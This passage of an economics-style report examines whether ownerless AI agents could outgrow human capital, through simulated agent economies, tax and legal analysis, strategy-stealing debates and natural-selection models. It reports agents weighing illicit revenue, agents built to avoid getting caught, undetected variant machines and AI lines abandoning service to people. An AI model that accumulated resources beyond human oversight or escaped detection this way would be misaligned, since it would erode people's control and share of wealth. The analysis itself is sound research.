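Qu and colleagues cite two cases with more income. In one, a developer reported that their agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about ten cents a post, so the agent made a profit only if each post cost less than that to write and publish. The other is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, which the BBC called a "crypto millionaire" in a 2025 headline. Qu and colleagues say that most such agents depend on a single source of money, usually issuing meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes. An agent can become rich that way, but a one-off rise in a coin's price doesn't give it a steady return to reinvest.

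Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may find that spam, phishing or other illicit work earns more than anything legal. The bans that kept sami out of ordinary work would strengthen the incentive to do such work, although well-aligned models would be less likely to act on it.

### What agents do when money is scarce

In August 2026, Zhang and Shang reported experiments in *AI Agent Economics* on how agents behave when they must earn energy to stay active. Each of 24 simulated worlds had six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days. An agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day to stay active and 0.08 units for each call to its language model, and stopped permanently at zero. The worlds offered three hacking puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an automatic checker awarded energy only for correct answers. The agents could also vote, talk and give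 energy to one another, but nobody told them how to trade or cooperate.

The agents earned about a quarter of what they cost to run. In the twelve main worlds, they solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units, while their daily charges and model calls came to about 3,800. Their starting balances covered most of the difference. There was enough work to support them, since each world offered puzzles worth 70 units a day and all six agents together cost about 29 units a day to run.

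The agents did support one another. They made 86 transfers in the main worlds, 34 of them to agents that didn't have enough energy for the next daily charge. Thirty of those recipients were still active after the charge. Such a transfer slows the donor's growth but keeps the energy within the group, so it wouldn't reduce the combined wealth of ownerless agents if they behaved this way.

In half of the main worlds, an elected agent decided who got each puzzle, and in the other half the system assigned puzzles at random. Elected agents gave themselves more of the work, and the gap between rich and poor agents widened. Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which running out of energy had no consequences. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in comparable worlds, but agents still contested elections and traded votes for access to puzzles. This is weak evidence that agents would keep competing for income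 once their survival was secure.

Fortune (2026) reported on simulated societies that were planned to run for 15 days. The one made up of GPT-5-mini agents ended after seven because the agents neglected to keep themselves alive. Models therefore differ in how well they stay solvent, and ownerless agents built on the worse ones would run out of money before reinvestment could matter.

### Where the first capital comes from

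The simplest source of starting capital is a gift. The $600 balances in OpenLife and the later allowance were gifts, and sami asked readers in a blog post to support it by buying a $5 collection of essays. A developer can also fund an agent and then give up any claim to its income, as in the independent-wallet arrangement. Pearson notes that if an agent had to post capital to register in the legal economy, it would first need a loan or money it had already made outside that system.

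Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that independent agents would acquire capital even if people owned all of it at first. Millidge calls this "value leakage", which is nearly the opposite of a leak as defined earlier, because the money adds to the agents' capital. Suppose people own all the land and rent it to agents that run factories. If the landlords charge one market rent, the most productive agents pay less than they could afford and keep the difference. To capture that difference, the landlords would have to act as a monopoly and know exactly how much each agent could pay. They are unlikely to know this in a new industry, where the agents understand the business better.

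Millidge then argues that even a small leakage eventually dilutes the original owners. If they lose 1 per cent of their share in each "round" of growth, their share halves after 69 rounds. But the length of a round matters a lot. If the economy doubles in a round and 1 per cent of the *gains* on people's capital goes to agents, people's share falls by only half a per cent, and it takes about 138 doublings to halve. Millidge thinks that in today's economy, incumbents probably get less than half of the value. If half the gains leaked, people's share would halve in fewer than three doublings.

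The historical example is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital at the start of the Industrial Revolution and lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. But the factory owners who displaced it were also people, so we can't infer from a high rate of past leakage to newcomers how much would go to ownerless agents. If the agents running the factories had human owners, those owners would receive the gains from low rent. Leakage can increase the capital of independent agents once they exist, but it doesn't explain why anyone would create them.

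Millidge concedes that there is "little direct economic incentive" to create independent agents, since people can get the same work from agents that follow their wishes. Independent agents are more likely to come from mistakes, from hostile people who create them deliberately, or from businesses gradually removing human supervision. Removing supervision could produce many agents that run themselves, but the businesses would have no reason to stop collecting the profits.

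### Giving up ownership to avoid tax

Avoiding tax could be the missing incentive for people to give up ownership of an agent. In a 2023 Bloomberg column that Fagan quotes, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that a person might program an AI to do their bidding, then "renounce ownership, and enjoy its services tax-free". Cowen also observed that agents can create other agents without instructions from anyone, and thought that nobody would own the new agents.

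The person in Cowen's example is still a beneficiary. An agent that works for its maker for free is distributing part of its surplus as services instead of cash, and it can't sell the time it spends on them. Tax avoidance therefore gives people a reason to give up legal ownership of an agent, but not to give up its benefits.

Fagan expects untaxed software to spread because it could still undercut competitors that pay tax. For simple services, such as preparing basic tax returns, Fagan suggests that a government might respond by providing the service itself, as the United States does with free online filing for people below an income limit.

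The size of this advantage depends on the profit margin. The agent from the start of the report charges $40 for a job and makes a $10 profit. If profits are taxed at 20 per cent, a taxed agent keeps $8. An untaxed one can charge $38 and keep the same $8, which saves its customers only 5 per cent, or it can charge $40 and keep all $10. If both charge $40 and reinvest everything they keep, the taxed agent grows as slowly as an untaxed one whose owner spends a fifth of its profit. The untaxed agent can use the extra $2 to win customers or to build up capital, but it can't use the same $2 for both.

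### Money without legal title

An agent that avoids tax by having no owner also has nobody to defend its property. If a company seized the agent's business, the agent would have to sue for conversion, the civil wrong of taking someone else's property. Fagan calls the idea of such a suit "fanciful if not procedurally impossible". The agent would have the same difficulty suing a thief.

The agent itself could also be captured, because Fagan would let whoever first takes untraceable software keep it, much as the law does with wild animals. A captured animal that escapes legally becomes wild again if it stays at large too long, so the owner of a runaway agent could similarly lose the right to recover it. Some rules give found property to local authorities instead of the finder. Where catching an agent would cost more than the agent is worth, Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay a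 bounty.

The more an ownerless agent saved, the more effort people and other agents would put into capturing it, because whoever succeeded could take its savings. The agent might have to spend a growing share of its surplus on security, which would leave less to reinvest.

Cryptocurrency offers some protection because, as Qu and colleagues note, nobody can disable a wallet through the currency's own rules. But a thief who gets the key can empty the wallet, and no bank can reverse the payment. Agents have also been easy to trick. One OpenLife agent received an access key in an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. The agent came to no serious harm, and the OpenLife agents afterwards began recording how much they trusted each contact.

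The lack of legal standing affects income as well as savings. According to *The Agent Economy* (2026), current agents cannot enter into binding agreements. A client who refuses to pay an ownerless agent therefore faces little legal risk. In the freelance example, the surplus disappears if clients fail to pay for 28 per cent of the successful work. The agent could ask for payment in advance, but the client would then risk losing the money, because nobody could sue the agent if it failed to deliver.

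Pearson describes money held outside the legal system as in many ways "trapped", because its holder can't use it to buy property or enforce contracts, and can't safely leave it with an intermediary. An agent might pay a person to open an account for it, but that person would have legal title and could keep the money.

A company with no members might solve the problem. Fagan, drawing on work by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, describes how someone could form a limited liability company, sign an agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. Under a model law for American states, such a company normally dissolves after 90 days without members. New York allows 180 days, or another period set in the company's agreement. Fagan considers it uncertain whether the company could lawfully continue after the grace period. If it could, it would be able to own property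 and sue thieves, but the tax authorities would also be able to find it.

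## Whether human-owned agents really reinvest less

An ownerless agent that keeps its whole surplus grows faster than human-owned agents only if some of their payouts are not reinvested. An owner who withdraws $100,000 of profit and buys a second agent with it has reinvested everything except tax and fees.

A 20 per cent tax on profit withdrawn from an agent would slow the owner's growth as much as spending a fifth of that profit. But an owner who wants growth has little reason to withdraw the money, because the agent can buy another agent directly.

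A large company can also reduce the tax on its payouts by buying back its own shares from holders who want cash, which leaves everyone else with a larger fraction of the company. American companies pay a 1 per cent tax on the value of their buybacks minus newly issued shares. If nothing else were lost to taxes or spending, this tax would cut the growth of people's capital from 10 to 9.9 per cent at most, and ownerless agents that began with 1 per cent of wealth would need about 5,000 years to catch up. Holders who sell may also owe tax on their gains, but those who don't sell can defer it.

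### What shareholders do with the money

Large American companies paid out at least 60 per cent of their operating earnings in the third quarter of 2025, according to a rough estimate based on the tax on buybacks. S&P Global (2025), which produces the S&P 500 index, calculated that this 1 per cent tax on net buybacks reduced the index companies' operating earnings by 0.36 per cent, so net buybacks were about 36 per cent of earnings. Total buybacks were $249 billion, and net buybacks can't be more than that, so earnings were at most about $690 billion. Buybacks and dividends together were $417.1 billion. Dividends alone were about 24 per cent of earnings.

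No figure is readily available for how much of their dividends shareholders reinvest, but a rough estimate is possible. Trammell reports that the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the public stock that households hold, and the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025) cites an estimate that the top 1 per cent save over 54 per cent of their disposable income, up from about 43 per cent in the 1980s. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated a saving rate of between 7 and 15 per cent for the next 9 per cent, according to Van Langenhove's *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States* (2025). If both groups save dividends at the same rate as their other income, together they reinvest about a third of the dividends they receive.

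Buybacks are harder to classify, because someone who sells shares to the company may spend the cash or buy other shares. If sellers treat the cash like a dividend, about 60 per cent of profits end up reinvested, including what the companies kept. If they reinvest all of it, the figure is about 84 per cent. At a 10 per cent return, ownerless agents that reinvested everything would hold half of all wealth after roughly 125 years in the first case and 315 in the second.

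This estimate leaves out pension funds and foreign shareholders, and it applies average saving rates to money that rich people may be especially likely to save. It still suggests that the second premise is true of shareholders as a group today. The premise is much less certain for the richest shareholders, who matter most if high savers end up with most of the wealth.

### Whether the rich save more

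Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether the rich save a larger share of their income, partly because a single year's income is a poor guide to who is rich. People save more in good years, so a household having an unusually good year can be mistaken for a rich one that habitually saves a lot. *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025) avoids this problem by estimating the lifetime earnings of American households and comparing them with each household's wealth, including pensions and Social Security. Among households whose heads were 48 to 62, the ratio of wealth to lifetime earnings was about 0.25 across the bottom 60 per cent of earners, 0.45 for those between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and 1.01 for the top 2 per cent.

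Some of that wealth came from rising asset prices, which make people richer without their having to spend less. When Llanes and colleagues removed unrealised capital gains, the top 2 per cent still had a ratio of 0.71, more than three times that of the bottom 60 per cent. They conclude that the rich do save more.

Van Langenhove, who followed the same American households from 2005 to 2021, gives capital gains a bigger role. Gains made up over 80 per cent of all saving by the wealthiest tenth. Their active saving, which is income minus consumption, was no higher as a share of their resources than that of households in the middle. Total saving also looks less unequal when measured against wealth instead of income. Measured that way, it is the growth rate of a household's wealth, which between 2001 and 2021 was 10 to 11 per cent a year for the wealthiest fifth and about 12 per cent for households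 just below the middle.

The two studies differ less than they seem to, at least for comparing human-owned agents with ownerless ones. A capital gain often reflects profits that a company kept and reinvested on its shareholders' behalf, and Llanes and colleagues note that a considerable portion of household saving happens this way. Share prices can also rise because investors will pay more for the same profits, which adds no machines. But an ownerless agent holding the same shares would get the same gain, so it would outgrow a human-owned agent only by the amount people consumed.

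A more serious weakness in human saving is that it doesn't last. Almost 30 per cent of the wealthiest households in Van Langenhove's data lost wealth in a given period. Llanes and colleagues, discussing Norwegian data, point out that rich retirees and young heirs save less than rich people in middle age. An ownerless agent wouldn't save less for either reason, because it doesn't retire or leave its money to heirs.

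Economic theory is consistent with the very rich saving nearly everything, but doesn't imply that they will. In simple models, people save partly as insurance against bad luck. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* explains that this motive weakens as they get richer, and they may even start spending more than their income. But in *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich*, Ma and Toda (2020) proved that under some conditions, which they found empirically plausible, the share of each additional dollar of wealth that a person with standard preferences consumes approaches zero as the person gets richer.

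The same result follows if people value wealth for its own sake. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) presents a model of this kind, in which households save 18 per cent of their income at the threshold of the top 5 per cent, 28 per cent at the top 1 per cent and 53 per cent at the top 0.1 per cent. If the appeal of more wealth fades more slowly than that of more consumption, the saving rate approaches 100 per cent as households get richer. Such a family would reinvest almost as large a share of its income as an ownerless agent, as long as its heirs felt the same way about wealth.

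### The strategy-stealing assumption

People could also deliberately match whatever a fast-growing agent does. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out this idea for unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people want. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources and aligned AI could use an analogous one to gain about as much. Their influence has to be flexible, like money, so that they can decide later what to use it for.

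The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory, where one player can adopt a strategy that would have been available to the other. In Christiano's version, people's AI finds a good plan through the same kind of search the unaligned AI used, without observing that AI or taking its plan. If reinvesting everything is the best way to grow, people's agents will discover that too, and people can tell them to do it.

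Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. The last is that people care about things other than long-run influence, such as eating well and taking holidays now. An AI that cares only about the distant future doesn't have these competing desires.

Suppose the AI has 1 per cent of all wealth and saves everything. People have the other 99 per cent, but they save only a tenth of it for the long run and eventually consume the rest. Their long-run savings therefore come to 9.9 per cent of the original wealth. If both funds earn the same return, the AI's share eventually rises to 1 ÷ 10.9, or about 9 per cent, and stays there.

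If a few people own the tenth of human wealth that is fully reinvested, and everyone else runs theirs down, the AI's share still settles at about 9 per cent. Humans then own the other 91 per cent, but most people have none of it.

Christiano therefore called this a one-time advantage for the AI that didn't change the basic logic of strategy-stealing. It is a one-time advantage only if people leave the long-run fund alone, as with the money set aside in the earlier calculation. If they spend nine-tenths of their income every year, their wealth grows at 1 per cent while the AI's grows at 10, and the AI owns half of everything in about 54 years.

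Christiano also suggested that a majority could recover the loss by taxing savers. In the example, people would have to take 89 per cent of the AI's capital and add it to their own long-run savings to bring its share back from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. If they taxed all savers at the same rate and consumed the revenue now, both funds would shrink by the same proportion and the AI's share would stay at 9 per cent.

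The cryptographer Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value. If people would decide on reflection that they should have cared far more about the future, then consuming the nine-tenths was a mistake they can't undo. Wei Dai later added that the loss might recur, because people's values can be inconsistent over time. Someone may sincerely plan to start saving next year, then make the same plan again a year later.

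Christiano shared some of this worry. He particularly feared that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which would increase the AI's share more than their failing to save would.

This exchange reflected a disagreement about what an obedient AI should do when its owner is foolish. Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also defer to the user's mistakes, and so will lose to an AI that doesn't have to. Christiano had in mind an owner who wants something like "make me money" while staying in control, and who leaves the planning to the AI. That answer works for investment decisions, but the owner can still spend the profits unless the AI is allowed to refuse.

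A participant in a 2025 forum debate over gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence step by step without a sudden AI takeover, added the same proviso. They argued that cheap, faithful AI representatives would let people keep roughly their initial share of capital, at least to the extent that they wanted to save it.

People may fail to copy the agents' risk-taking as well as their saving. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai describes a game in which at most one of two players, A and B, can win. A gets 3 points for winning and 2 if B wins. B gets 3 for winning and nothing if A wins. Neither gets anything if both lose. Each in turn may press a button that gives a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. B will press it if given the chance. Pressing first is worth 1.8 points to A on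 average, but surrendering and letting B win is worth 2, so A surrenders. Similarly, people who would rather lose some wealth than risk a disaster could give way to agents that don't mind the risk, no matter how much the people save.

Wei Dai also mentions failing to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI companies, even though it was legal and widely known and Dai had thought about AI for decades.

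### Saving more in response to competition

Today's saving rates may be a poor guide to what people would do if they could see themselves losing ground. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some uncertain date. When it does, wages stop going to workers and go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of that AI labour depends on how much capital it has on the day:

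*household's AI labour* ∝ (*household's capital* ÷ *total capital*)^λ.

The exponent λ measures how strongly the amount a household gets depends on its wealth. When λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. When it is 1, a household that is 10 per cent richer gets 10 per cent more, and when it is 2, it gets 21 per cent more. Maresca took the likely dates from published forecasts and assumed that productivity would grow by 30 per cent a year afterwards.

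With λ at 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, against about 3 per cent when wealth has no effect on who gets the AI labour. Rates rise because capital gives its owner a claim on AI labour later as well as income now, whereas a bond pays only interest. Households will therefore lend only at a high rate, even though their additional saving lowers what capital earns.

Maresca calls the result a form of prisoner's dilemma. Every household saves more to get ahead of the others, so they all consume less and none gets ahead. But if some of the capital belonged to ownerless agents that already saved everything, the extra saving would preserve households' combined share of the capital against the agents, even though no household gained on its neighbours.

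The model therefore gives a reason to expect that competition would narrow the gap in retention rates, but it is limited as evidence. It assumes that AI labour is divided by a rule that rewards wealth held on a single day, so households lose the incentive to save for a share once the AI arrives, while ownerless agents would go on reinvesting. It also assumes that households share a forecast that, as Maresca acknowledges, most real households probably don't have. And the people with most to lose may have no money to save. Trammell puts the share of Americans with zero or negative wealth at about 25 per cent.

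### What ownerless agents would spend money on

Trammell's essay counts charitable trusts that spend slowly among the likely owners of future capital. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it funny that the essay included these trusts but not AIs. He argues that AIs will end up with all the capital if they can own property, and that they don't "consume" the way people do. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in a comment on Trammell's essay, also predicted that people's share of capital would fall to roughly zero, mainly because AIs would understand new kinds of capital better than people would.

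Kulveit's argument is about returns and would hold even if people saved everything. Mowshowitz's point about consumption needs more care, because an AI can use up resources on anything it values, as the agent that parses Proust all day would. An agent whose goal is to prove theorems or keep an archive online has to choose between spending now and spending later, as a person does. Only an agent that values growth itself, or something in the distant future, has a reason to put off all such spending. Even the agent with the distant goal would stop accumulating when it began to pursue that goal.

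Rivalry could be a larger drain. In another example from the same discussion, Wei Dai imagines two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If one burns a quarter of a galaxy, the other's best response is to burn a quarter too. Both therefore destroy half of what they had, split the second galaxy evenly and finish with three-quarters of a galaxy each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, each would have a full galaxy.

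The waste grows with the number of rivals. Under the same rules, ten equal rivals would together spend nine-tenths of the prize's value competing for it. Thousands of ownerless agents competing for the same clients or computing power could waste much of their surplus this way, for example on advertising that only cancels out other agents' advertising.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that a race for galaxies would be so wasteful, since a small fraction of a player's resources would buy probes that travel at close to the greatest possible speed. Races like this are wasteful when spending more keeps winning a larger share. That is probably true of advertising, and perhaps of security if thieves go after the least protected wallet. Human-owned agents would be in these races too, but their owners can call the police or sue, while ownerless agents would have to pay for more of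 their own protection.

Such costs can add up quickly for the freelance agent from the previous section, which made a surplus of $6,400 on 100 projects after paying $1,000 for cloud computing. Suppose it has no owner to restart it after a failure, so it spends another $1,000, or 16 per cent of the surplus, on a second host to keep a spare copy running. It spends the remaining $5,400 on new copies, but one in five never finds a client, which wastes $1,080. The agent has then reinvested about two-thirds of its surplus, within the range of 60 to 84 per cent estimated for shareholders.

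## Whether markets would favour machines that build more machines

So far, an owner or an agent has always decided how much to reinvest. Competition could also favour reinvestment without anyone choosing it, if machines that put slightly more of their output into building machines became more common with each generation. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) worked out when ordinary buying and selling would prevent this. Theirs is the closest formal model of the worry about ownerless agents, although every machine in it has an owner.

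### An economy with three goods

The economy has hardware, electricity and a consumption good, which stands for everything people want. Hardware and electricity together produce output, and each unit of output can become either new hardware or something to consume. The supply of electricity is fixed. Hardware lasts for one period, so people can consume only what is left after the economy has replaced its machines:

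*consumption* = *output* − *hardware*.

Production is efficient when consumption is as high as it can be. Suppose that *H* machines sharing 100 units of electricity produce 400*H* ÷ (*H* + 100) units of output. A hundred machines then produce 200 units, of which 100 replace the machines and 100 go to people. With 50 machines, people get 83 units, and with 200 they get 67. With 300 machines, replacing them takes the entire output, leaving nothing for people.

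Each firm runs one machine. The firm chooses how much electricity to buy, but the machine's software fixes the number of units of hardware it makes, *h*. The machine makes these first, then uses any remaining electricity to make consumption goods. It also copies its software onto the new hardware, so its descendants have the same *h*. In the efficient economy *h* is 1, so each machine makes just enough hardware to replace itself.

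Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with a slightly higher *h*. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if such variants die out or remain a negligible fraction of all machines.

### What buyers can see

If buyers can tell exactly what *h* a machine has, each kind of machine has its own price, and the efficient economy can be stable, for example if nobody will pay anything for a machine with an *h* above 1. In the illustration, a unit of electricity costs the same as a unit of the consumption good. A standard machine uses one unit of electricity to make one new machine and one consumption good, and selling the consumption good covers the electricity bill. A variant with an *h* of 1.5 uses the same electricity to make one and a half worthless machines and half a consumption good, so its owner loses half a unit by running it. Owners therefore unplug these machines, and the variant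 dies out.

If buyers can't tell machines apart, the variant sells for the same price as the others and gets the same electricity. Its owner has no reason to object if hardware and consumption goods sell for the same price. Suppose a variant makes 2 per cent more hardware per period than a standard machine and starts as 1 per cent of all machines. After 100 periods, its numbers have grown about 7.2-fold relative to standard machines, bringing it to about 7 per cent of the total. It reaches half after 232 periods. People would hardly notice the early stages, since consumption in this example is down by only about 0.3 per cent after 100 periods.

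Ely and Szentes prove that in this case the only stable equilibrium is the one where machines make only machines. In the illustration, that is the economy with 300 machines. No variant can grow there, because each machine gets just enough electricity to make one copy of itself, however high its *h*.

The main result covers an intermediate case, in which a firm buying a machine first sees a reading, with some random error, of how much hardware the machine's "parent" produced. However small the error, zero consumption is again the only stable outcome.

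To see why precise readings don't help, suppose the error never exceeds 10 per cent either way and large errors are rarer than small ones (the figures below use a triangular distribution). Standard machines then read between 0.9 and 1.1, so any machine that reads above 1.1 must be a variant. Suppose also that buyers respond as harshly as possible and scrap every copy that machine has made.

| Extra hardware the variant makes | Chance that buyers catch it | Net growth per period |
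|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | −4.3% |
| 2% | 2% | about zero |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |

Halving the deviation halves the variant's gain but cuts its chance of being caught to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always gives the variant a net advantage. Ely and Szentes show this by multiplying *h* by the probability that the reading stays within the normal range. The product is 1 for a standard machine. As *h* rises just above 1, the number of copies rises in proportion while that probability hardly falls at first, so the product rises above 1.

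More accurate readings slow the process. If the largest error fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the fastest-growing variant would make only about 0.01 per cent more hardware than a standard machine. It would need about 92,000 periods to go from 1 per cent to half of all machines, compared with about 930 at the 10 per cent error. The theorem holds in both cases because it concerns which outcomes can last, regardless of how long they take to arise.

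### Owners with nothing to consume

People own every firm and all the electricity in this economy, so reinvestment can displace consumption even without ownerless agents. In the zero-consumption outcome, people starve while still owning 100 per cent of the wealth, and hardware and electricity both have a price of zero. The four premises about ownerless agents lead instead to a smaller human share of wealth, which people could survive comfortably.

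An ownerless machine would have no advantage in the efficient version of this economy. It would have to sell consumption goods to buy electricity. In the illustration, it would make two units of output from one unit of electricity, sell one to pay the bill, and use the other to replace itself. Buying more or less electricity wouldn't help, because competition between firms has already removed any profit from hardware. An agent's growth is its retention rate times its return, which is zero here. The variants grow only because firms fail to recognise them and keep buying them and paying for their electricity.

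That conclusion depends on the economy being stationary. In a growing economy where capital earned a positive return, an ownerless machine would have something to reinvest.

### Copying errors, audits and learning

The theorem requires variants that differ from the standard machine by arbitrarily small amounts and pass the exact difference on to their copies. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, object to evolutionary arguments about AI partly because nobody has explained where such mutations would come from. The mutations might be copying errors or deliberate changes by designers, and might be small or large. Designers also replace whole systems at once and borrow from competitors, which gives natural selection less to act on than a steady series of small changes would.

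Copying errors in software are also easy to detect. A firm can reject any machine whose code differs from a tested version, without understanding what the code does. This check would be enough to put the variants in a separate market with a lower price, as in the first case, but not if the software legitimately changes every week or the agents learn as they work.

Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. Copies share the same software, so an auditor could average the readings from many of them. With errors like those in the table, readings from about 70 copies would show a 2 per cent bias beyond reasonable doubt (four standard errors). A bias of 0.1 per cent would take about 27,000 copies, which is still feasible for popular software. Firms could then recall the whole line, whereas firms in the model can only mark down individual machines.

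The shape of the error distribution matters too. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability density has no jumps, so errors close to the maximum are very rare. If instead every error between −10 and +10 per cent were equally likely, a variant making 2 per cent more hardware would have a 10 per cent chance of being caught, and one making 0.1 per cent more would have a 0.5 per cent chance. If buyers scrapped the copies of every variant they caught, each kind of variant would lose more than it gained, and the efficient economy would survive.

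Firms in the model never learn from experience. They treat any reading in the normal range as proof that the machine is standard, even after variants have become common. A firm that had been misled before would pay less for a machine with a reading of 1.09. The discount would grow as variants spread, so learning might limit the number of variants.

Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an early draft, suggested three further changes. The first was to drop the assumption of constant returns to scale, since rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. But the fixed supply of electricity already limits the number of machines, and higher costs would stop a variant from taking over only if they hurt it more than its rivals. The second was to allow more contracts, since people's only strategy is to destroy variants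 they detect. The machines follow a fixed rule and can't respond to incentives, but their sellers could, for example if they had to refund buyers when a machine's bias was discovered. The third was to consider variants that grow at the expense of other machines instead of people. If those grew fastest, they might win without reducing people's consumption.

The model leaves out law, but Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may require registration of agents, keep records of their past behaviour, and set minimum standards for their training and testing. Records that linked every copy to its line would make the averaging described above much easier.

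Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as industries that customers' preferences, regulation and liability made safer despite fierce competition. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed poor security at the airline Pan Am, which then paid costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. These examples are less reassuring about machines that overproduce hardware by 2 per cent, because the early loss of consumption would be smaller than an economy's usual fluctuations and so harder to notice than a plane crash.

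It would not stay small, though. Ely and Szentes follow the variants only while there are too few to affect prices, and don't trace how the economy would get from there to zero consumption. Along the way, people would see their living standards fall while factories built more and more machines. In this model, people also control the electricity supply throughout, so they could cut it off.

### Who does the selecting

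Hendrycks (2023) made an earlier, less formal version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argued that AI agents will meet all three and that competition will favour "selfish" ones, meaning those that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, a company might tell its agent not to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options and will tend to earn more, so other companies copy it.

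In that example, the agent spreads because it makes money for its owner. The variants in Ely and Szentes's model are no more profitable than other machines, but they spread because buyers can't tell the difference. The result therefore doesn't depend on owners preferring bad agents.

Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that selection doesn't produce selfishness when people choose what reproduces. Dog breeders have selected for obedience and gentleness for centuries, and aggressive dogs often get no chance to breed. They think AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry makes the same point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code but human designers set the tests used to judge which versions are good at coding.

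This reply works much better for human-owned agents than for ownerless ones. Boudry and Friederich say that an animal goes feral when it escapes human control over its breeding, and they agree that AI systems competing for resources and copying themselves without supervision could be a grave danger. An ownerless agent that pays for its own copies would be feral by this definition. Customers would still influence which agents prospered, but they would be looking for a good website or a cheap taxi and would have no reason to care what the agent did with its profits.

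Customers can also select for something they don't want. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an agent whose prompt was an altered copy of a successful agent's.

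In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In the other, they paid one unit for every token (roughly a short word) they wrote, and nothing for mistakes. Their token use fell by about half, and accuracy dropped to 10 per cent. The surviving prompts had lines such as "You are a silent calculator". No agent had planned this, since none knew the payment rule, remembered earlier rounds or received any feedback.

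The collapse happened because AI models usually do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, so selecting against writing also selected against accuracy. Something similar could happen to payouts if, for instance, whatever made agents cheap to run also made them worse at serving their owners. But the researchers asked a language model to vary the prompts and then paid for wrong answers, and few real customers would keep paying for those for long. The fine in the first market was enough to produce accurate agents. The experiment therefore supports the idea that unpriced qualities can decline quickly, but also suggests that buyers can prevent this when they can check the work.

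### When self-reliance beats being useful

Agents may also do things for people because they need people's help. In the model described earlier, a line of AI systems prepares for shocks either by serving people, who then restore it first, or by investing in its own recovery. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, published in November 2026, gives a condition under which the line in this model would grow faster by looking after itself.

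Self-reliance wins when

*ζ* > *r* × *h* ÷ *c*.

Here *ζ* is the recovery the line gets per unit of income it invests in itself, and *c* is the fraction of its income that a system gives up when it serves people. On the human side of the condition, *h* is the amount of help a restored system gets, and *r* measures how well people direct that help. (This *h* is unrelated to the one in Ely and Szentes's model.) *r* equals the chance that people restore a system that served them minus the chance that they restore one that didn't.

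For example, suppose serving people costs a system 10 per cent of its income, human help is worth one extra copy after a shock, and a shock hits one generation in 20. If people help 95 per cent of the systems that served them and 5 per cent of those that didn't, *r* is 0.9 and the threshold is 9. Below the threshold, about 45 per cent of the systems in the fastest-growing line serve people, which costs the line about 4.5 per cent of its total income. Just above the threshold, service to people stops abruptly, because the line still spends about 4.5 per cent preparing for shocks but puts all of it into its own recovery.

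People can delay the switch by giving more help or directing it better. If they doubled the help, the threshold would rise from 9 to 18. If they directed it less carefully, helping 75 per cent of the systems that served them and 25 per cent of those that didn't, it would fall to 5. But better technology would presumably keep raising *ζ*. If *ζ* doubled every three years, doubling the help would delay the switch by only three years.

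People may also stop directing their help well. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, but everyone benefits from the resulting services, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. In the model, when everyone shares the benefits equally, eventually no one checks.

The condition assumes that people give help only after shocks and pay nothing at other times. If they also reward systems in normal times, and enough of the reward goes to the systems that serve them to cover the cost of the service, the fastest-growing line serves people all the time. A freelance agent whose clients pay the full price is in that position. The switch to self-reliance therefore mainly threatens services that people value but don't pay for, which could include leaving people land, energy or political influence.

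Selection could also take a long time to bring about the switch. In three simulated cases, a population of AI systems typically needed between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to the fastest-growing mix of behaviour. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is at least three centuries. AI systems that could work out their own best strategy wouldn't have to wait for selection.

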